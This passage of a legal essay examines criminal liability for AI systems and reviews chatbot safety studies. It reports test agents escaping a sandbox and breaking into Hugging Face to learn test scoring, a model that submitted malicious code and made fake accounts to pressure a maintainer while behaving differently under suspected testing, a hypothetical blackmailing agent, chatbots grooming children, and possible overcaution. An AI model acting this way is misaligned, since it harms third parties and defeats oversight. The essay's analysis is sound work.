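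2. **Natural and probable consequence.** The manager told the agent to break into former customers' email accounts, and it went on to blackmail one of them. She planned only the first crime but is guilty of the second too if it was foreseeable. Hallevy also uses this model for a manager who planned no crime and was merely careless. She could be guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence, and blackmail requires more.
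3. **Direct liability.** The manager gave lawful instructions, the company tested the agent properly, and nobody could have foreseen the threat. The agent itself is guilty if it satisfies every element of blackmail, including the mental element.

The second model goes beyond existing law. Abbott and Sarch point out that the American rule of that name normally applies only to someone who is already an accomplice to another crime. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is evidence of intent but does not replace it.

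The first two models don't require the AI system to be a legal person, because the defendant is human. *Forms of Robot Liability* accepts that human liability can be adequate where a prosecutor can prove inadequate programming or testing and identify who was responsible. Only direct liability makes the AI system itself a defendant. Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system, and would hold the system criminally liable in addition to any guilty human.

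The blackmailing agent is a better candidate for this than a chatbot that produces a single abnormal reply, because investigators could test whether the agent adjusts its threats to get renewals. But even if it satisfied every element of the offence, a court would still need a reason to punish it.

### Why Abbott and Sarch would not punish AI

Abbott and Sarch begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program created as an artwork. It received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, where it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Both were shown in a Swiss gallery. In 2015 the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

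Nobody needed to prosecute that program, because people had deployed it on a market for illegal goods. A harder case is a hypothetical program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. Both its programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

Abbott and Sarch hold that punishment is justified only if it does enough good, does not violate principles such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve, and has no better alternative. They think punishing AI could pass the first two tests. On their account, the criminal law condemns conduct that shows too little regard for the interests the law protects. A company shows such disregard if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on. A court could say the same of an AI system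 that can take account of people's interests and legal rules but acts as if they did not matter. This would be a legal fiction, and they do not claim that the system is morally responsible.

It fails their third test. One drawback is what they call rights creep. American companies began with limited rights, and the Supreme Court has since protected their political spending in *Citizens United* (2010) and a company's religious objections in *Hobby Lobby* (2014). An AI system that became a legal person only so that courts could convict it might gain rights in the same way. Convictions could also encourage people to see machines as responsible members of society and to trust them too much.

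Instead, they would create offences of using AI maliciously or recklessly and of failing to design, test or monitor it responsibly. Every system would also have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. That person would commit a crime by neglecting their duty to supervise the system. For compensation, they suggest wider civil liability or a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which a tax on vaccines pays for.

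The Responsible Person gives investigators somebody to question but does not close the gap completely. If the supplier of the shopping program supervised it properly, nobody is guilty of the students' deaths. Abbott and Sarch consider convicting the Responsible Person without fault, perhaps with fines only, but have serious reservations about punishing someone who did nothing wrong. The remaining gap seems worth accepting, provided the families receive compensation.

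### Whether punishment would achieve anything

The usual purposes of punishment are to give offenders what they deserve, deter crime, prevent offenders from repeating it, and condemn what happened. All four assume that the offender is one individual and is still that individual at trial, but an AI system can be copied, retrained or switched off before then.

This most weakens desert as a reason to punish an AI system. Suppose the agent that blackmailed the man was one of 5,000 copies running that night. Any of the others might have made the same threat if given the same customer and instructions. The court could punish the copy that did it, but that copy is no worse than the rest and stopped running when its task ended. The court could instead punish the underlying model, but nearly all of the model's copies did nothing wrong. By the time of the trial, the company may also have retrained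 the model so that it no longer threatens anyone, and the version that made the threat may exist only as a stored file.

Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems have no feelings or welfare, and that punishing them therefore cannot be unfair to them. If so, it is hard to see how punishment could give them what they deserve either. But if AI systems do have feelings or welfare, punishing 5,000 copies for what one of them did could be a terrible injustice.

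Punishment deters people who remember their own sentence or hear about someone else's. A conviction would not change the agent's behaviour unless the company retrained it, and Abbott and Sarch accept that present systems are not designed to respond to the punishment of other systems. They argue that destroying a profitable system would still deter its developers and owners. Medieval English law did something similar. If a man fell from a tree and died, the tree was forfeited and its owner bore the loss. But a court that wants to deter an owner can impose a fine and choose the amount. Deleting one copy of a model costs the company almost nothing, while deleting every copy could destroy an investment of many millions of pounds because of one threat.

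Prevention looks much more promising. Switching off every copy stops the blackmail more reliably than prison stops a burglar, and retraining may remove the fault while keeping the useful parts of the system. But a court or regulator can order the company to do either without trying the model. A criminal trial might make prevention harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an agent that had probably blackmailed someone could be put back into use after an acquittal. No order would be fully effective if other people had already downloaded the model.

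The remaining reason to convict an AI system is to condemn what it did. The law professor Christina Mulligan, whom Abbott and Sarch discuss, argued in 2018 that revenge against robots may be necessary to satisfy their victims psychologically. By convicting a robot, a court would tell the victim that he had suffered a wrong and not just a malfunction. People readily see minds in machines built to seem human, and they might lose respect for a criminal law that treated such a machine as blameless.

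Abbott and Sarch reply that popular demand does not make a punishment just. They also raise the possibility of convicting a system without punishing it, which would avoid the question of whether a machine can suffer a penalty. The man might still prefer to hear a court condemn the company that sold him a companion, kept his conversations and gave them to the agent. If the verdict named only the agent, he could reasonably feel that the company had escaped blame.

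### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues, who want AI agents designed to obey the law, think the law could place duties directly on these agents without giving them rights or full legal personality. They call an agent with such duties a legal actor. A court could then find that the agent itself had broken the law against blackmail, rather than that a person in its place would have done so. It could use that finding to hold the company liable or to cancel the man's renewal.

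Current statutes still use the comparison. Kolt notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 express it in the same words. He adds that AI agents already comply with the law or violate it in practice, whatever their formal status. Giving agents a legal duty to comply would make the law simpler to state, but someone would still have to bear the consequences of a breach.

Hernandez Delgado points to existing bodies that work this way. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and associations of flat owners. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets, and can be sued or fined in their own names. British authorised unit trusts are similar, with a manager or trustee who answers for them, and an English admiralty court can hear a claim against a ship. An AI agent could likewise have money set aside to pay fines, a human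 representative, and a licence that a regulator could withdraw.

These examples show that the law can attach liability to a pool of assets without calling it a person, but they are less helpful on duties. An investment fund acts only through people, so when it breaks a rule, a human manager has broken it. The blackmailing agent acts without a manager, which is the reason for wanting to give it duties.

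An agent with no rights also has no reason of its own to care whether its fund pays a fine. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to reward agents for keeping their contracts. Trusted human intermediaries would hold the enforceable rights and promise to pass the benefit on to the agent in whatever form it asked for. The agent could not enforce that promise, because the power to enforce it would itself be a right. Hernandez Delgado's more basic criticism is that a legal duty does not make a model obey, since the model may comply only during tests.

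Criminal defendants have rights to a lawyer, to challenge the evidence and to appeal, and a conviction means little without them. If an AI agent had none of these rights, its companion company would presumably conduct its defence, though the company might be better off if the agent lost. This difficulty applies equally to Abbott and Sarch's idea of a personality made only of obligations.

### A defendant that shields its maker

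Suppose the law made each agent a separate legal person, responsible for its own crimes. The companion company gives the agent £1,000, and the agent passes everything it earns to the company. When a court fines the agent £250,000, it pays the £1,000 and shuts down. The next morning the company starts an identical agent under a new name. Companies already try this with poorly funded subsidiaries, and courts sometimes make the owners pay, but a subsidiary has directors whom a prosecutor can question.

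The Law Commission's first reason against legal personality for AI is that systems could become "liability shields" for developers. Its second is that a claim against a system would be worth bringing only if the system held money, which is difficult to arrange. In favour of personality, it could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from that liability, and give the systems themselves a reason to act safely. The innovation argument treats as a benefit the same protection for developers that the first objection warns about.

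The Commission published the paper in July 2025 to start a discussion, and the paper proposes no reforms. It illustrates the gap with an AI system that handles a company's messages to investors and learns that lies persuade more of them to sign. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012. If nobody at the company knew about the lies or was reckless, there may be no one to convict. The Commission does not assume that this is a fault in the law, since plenty of harm caused by humans also leads to no conviction.

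If Parliament wanted to create AI persons, it would have to decide which systems qualify, perhaps by their autonomy, awareness and intentionality, and whether they need owners, as companies have shareholders. It would also need a register of them and a way to punish them. The Commission calls the idea "perhaps, radical" and doubts that any present system is advanced enough, but expects people to consider it more seriously as AI improves. The European Parliament raised a similar possibility for robots in February 2017. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the idea had gone no further by the time the Commission wrote.

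Some American states have ruled the idea out. Idaho has prohibited granting personhood to AI since July 2022, and Utah has barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising it since May 2024. Both laws list AI alongside animals and features of the natural environment. They were passed mainly in response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other parts of nature, rather than out of concern about makers using AI to avoid liability.

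That concern is much clearer in Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make the people behind them responsible for the harm they cause. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. A similar Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, failed in 2025, and legislators filed new versions for the 2026 session.

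Denying AI systems legal personality does not by itself make anyone else liable. In Idaho, the blackmailing agent could not be a defendant, but a manager who had given it lawful instructions and tested it properly would not be guilty either. The rules in the Ohio and Missouri bills about who is responsible for harm would therefore matter more to the man it blackmailed than the declaration that the agent is not a person.

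## What tests and incidents show about how models behave

The failure rates in the garage examples are invented, but since 2025 researchers have measured some real ones, mostly by posing as children, would-be attackers or suicidal people and scoring chatbots' replies. AI agents have also broken into a real company's computers, so the human-comparison test can now be applied to acts as well as words.

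Many people use AI chatbots, often when they are vulnerable. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* cites a Pew survey in which 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British survey from late 2025 in which 37 per cent of adults had used one for their mental health. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

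### Child accounts on Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI, the app Sewell Setzer had used. Adults from this American campaign group opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and told each character the child's age. They talked to 50 popular characters for 15 minutes each, then had longer conversations with 26 of them. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

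"Harmful" here covers much more than crime. The grooming category includes flirting, excessive praise, cuddling and calling a relationship special, and an adult who did only those things might have committed no offence. In other replies in the same category, adult characters simulated sexual acts with the child accounts and told them to hide the relationship from their parents. The published count does not separate criminal replies from merely repellent ones, but the group also published its transcripts, so a lawyer could sort the 296 replies.

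One exchange is relevant to intent. After the app's filter blocked a sexual message from a 21-year-old character, the character pressed the 12-year-old to move to a "private" chat, although the chat was already private. A jury would readily infer a sexual purpose if a man did that, but the same behavior from a chatbot may show only that the model had learned how such men write.

The figures do not show how often an ordinary child would meet such replies. The researchers counted the harmful replies but not the total number of replies, dropped the 24 characters whose conversation was too dull, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also scored the results while campaigning to keep under-18s off the app. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s about two months after the report came out, so children are no longer supposed to have access to the service that was tested.

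The children in this test were really adults, which matters more in science than in law. Real children may write differently, but a man who believes that a police decoy is a child can be guilty of an attempt. The attorneys general's example of a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old with a 12-year-old girl matches a conversation in this test, so the girl was probably a researcher. If a man had written the chatbot's messages believing she was 12, he could not have used her real age as a defense.

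### Help with planning an attack

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots between November and December 2025, and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and took the chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Some of the accounts were in the United States and others in Ireland, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026).

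Engadget reported that the ten chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. Eight of them helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses. Claude's result makes it hard for the other companies to argue that a more cautious chatbot was impossible to build.

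It is less clear how much of the 75 per cent would be criminal. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says the researchers' prompts included clues to the user's motives, such as racist language. A person who noticed the clues and answered anyway would have taken a serious risk, but many of these answers would fall outside the encouragement offences, which do not cover people who are merely reckless.

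In seven cases, Character.AI's chatbots went further and encouraged violence, once against a politician the user disliked. Those replies resemble the message about the garage, and a person who sent them and meant them could be charged with solicitation.

CCDH, which campaigns for tighter regulation, chose the scenarios, so its average is weak evidence about typical use. Google and OpenAI told CNN that they had introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. But new models are not always safer. CCDH had earlier tested ChatGPT, also with accounts for 13-year-olds. When it put the same questions to GPT-5, the share of harmful responses rose from 43 to 53 per cent, according to Better Internet for Kids. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and in May 2026 CCDH was planning to test GPT-6.

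### Replies to people in distress

Academic tests of how models respond to suicidal users are more careful and cover newer models. In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested six models with a scripted conversation of 21 messages about everyday tasks. The user gave five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time over the conversation. Support workers from a mental health service in London had decided how strong a response each case needed, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside. Another AI model scored more than 7,400 conversations against the support workers' standard.

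| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested some support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

This is a serious problem for the companion company, because a boy who talks to a chatbot every night is likely to reveal his troubles gradually. It hardly matters under the criminal law, which rarely punishes a friend for failing to notice distress. The human-comparison test therefore gives the same result for the 3 per cent and the 87 per cent.

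Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' specifications may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to share information that users would want even if they have not asked for it, while under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant must not override what the user has asked for. The experiment cannot show whether this is the cause. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the consumer apps' filters and instructions. An Anthropic model scored the replies, which might raise suspicion about Claude's lead, but its scores agreed closely with those of a researcher who checked 80 replies without knowing how the hints had been arranged.

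*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) covers suicide and self-harm. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and set the scoring criteria, and three AI judges scored 25 models. The median model met 94.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46 per cent of those for calming the situation. Models did about equally well with users under and over 18.

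The best model met 88.4 per cent of all the weighted criteria. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, but someone in crisis may not read to the end of them.

The worst behaviour occurred in much longer conversations. Trained testers tried to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and they succeeded in 18. Most of the faults were flattery, emotional dependency or the reinforcement of psychosis, but in some transcripts the model validated suicidal intent, which comes closest to the conduct element of the offence of encouraging suicide. Ordinary users would not see misbehaviour at this rate, because the testers were deliberately provoking the model.

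Other tests make models look better or worse depending on what they count. *K-Bench* (2026) covers 33 models and 200 simulated conversations, and the leading models scored above 95 for handling risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) counts how often models directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so 22 per cent of the time and the Chinese model Kimi K2 27 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 series did so more often. The questions range from low to high risk, so a direct answer may be a public health fact or practical help with a suicide, a difference that would matter a great deal to an American court after *Melchert-Dinkel*.

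Two studies cited by Peart and colleagues compare models with people. In one, models responded inappropriately to at least 20 per cent of mental health scenarios on average, compared with 7 per cent for sixteen human therapists. In the other, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Neither study measures crime, but they suggest that the agreeable chatbot in the garage case exaggerates a tendency that real models have.

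### Silence and refusal

A chatbot can also fail people by saying too little. One model in Rein and colleagues' test returned nothing in 7.5 per cent of conversations. It was silent in 34.2 per cent of those in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning a suicide. Whatever caused the silence, it was poorly targeted. Both a test that rewards refusal and the criminal law would have counted every blank reply as a success.

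More often, the models recognised the crisis but offered incomplete help. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. But when the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5 per cent still offered some route to human help.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found that risky replies to suicidal users came mainly from inattention to what the user had disclosed, along with refusals to engage. When the researchers suppressed refusal inside the models, or told the models that the user was expressing suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes another study in which only 4 per cent of replies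 contained evidence-based advice on preventing suicide, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious.

Miers and Yeh predict that liability will make this worse. These studies neither confirm nor refute that prediction, because none compares a company's chatbot before and after a lawsuit. In the British survey, 20 per cent of those who had used chatbots for their mental health said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide.

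### Scoring replies against an offence

These researchers scored replies for harm, helpfulness or clinical quality. None checked the replies against the elements of an offence, so their percentages are not crime rates.

| What the researchers counted | Nearest offence | What a prosecutor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming replies to child accounts | Sexual communication with a child; inciting a child to sexual activity | Which replies were sexual, and for what purpose |
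| Actionable help with an attack | Assisting crime | Belief that the user would attack |
| Encouragement of violence | Solicitation | A specific crime, and intent that it happen |
| Failure to suggest support | Usually none | A legal duty to act |

To measure crimes, a study would have to start with one offence in one jurisdiction, such as encouraging suicide in England. Criminal lawyers, rather than clinicians, would break the offence in the Suicide Act into separate questions, starting with whether a model's reply was capable of encouraging suicide. They would answer these questions without knowing which model wrote the reply. Each conversation would also need a matching version in which the user is plainly writing fiction.

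The mental element is harder to score. The lawyers could leave it out and report only how often a model meets the conduct element, which would be enough for a designer and some regulators. Or they could ask what a person who wrote the reply must have meant, then change a fact and rerun the conversation, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4. Either way, they should report conduct separately from the mental element, because a single figure for "criminal replies" would hide the assumption it depends on.

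They would also need a human baseline, perhaps from volunteers who play the friend in the same conversations. And they would need a great many conversations, because if a model encourages suicide once in every 1,000, a test of 718 has about an even chance of missing it (0.999⁷¹⁸ ≈ 0.49). Only the companies have enough real conversations to measure behavior this rare.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

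The conduct element can be easier to establish with AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

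METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

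If OpenAI had hired 700 human security testers and they had done the same, the obvious federal charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The testers would not need to have wanted money or meant any damage, and it would be no defence that they only wanted a good mark. Prosecutors could add a conspiracy charge because the testers had worked together.

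The agents' behaviour also supports a finding of intent much better than one odd reply from a chatbot does. Breaking in was a means of getting information, and they kept at it for days. Investigators could rerun the test with the scoring rules supplied at the start. If the agents then did not break in, that would suggest they had intended the break-in as a means of getting the rules.

If 700 human testers had carried out the same intrusion, they could have been guilty, and the federal rule of attribution might have made their crime OpenAI's too. But agents carried it out, so no employee committed the offence, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. Carelessness about whether agents will escape is not the same as intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers. On the present facts, a court probably could not convict any person or company of the hacking. Diamantis's proposal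 to treat algorithms as employees would help to close this gap.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

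A person who did this in Britain could be charged under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 with attempting to impair a computer without authority. Her best defence would be that she thought the project was part of the exercise. The institute ran something close to a test of that defence when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A jury that heard this about a human defendant would probably not believe that she had made this mistake.

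The evidence is weaker for a model, because it may not have believed what the institute told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they had become more law-abiding or only more suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

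If the attack had done damage, blame would have been hard to assign. Anthropic trained the model, and the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, but neither wanted an attack on a third party.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The suit is civil and had only just begun in early December. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and by misleading people about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

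These allegations do not require Bonta to show that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face, because they concern what people at OpenAI did and said before and after the attack. He would have to prove intentional access if he relied on a violation of a hacking statute as the "unlawful" practice. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he can prove that, the intrusion is not one of Nerantzi and Sartor's hard AI crimes, in which no human is to blame.

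OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not help show that the danger was a surprise. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each user reached by a misleading statement counted as one, the total could be enormous. He also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's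 users, starting with Florida, according to its Attorney General. Bonta's suit differs because the victim of the intrusion was another company, which had not asked OpenAI's agents for anything.
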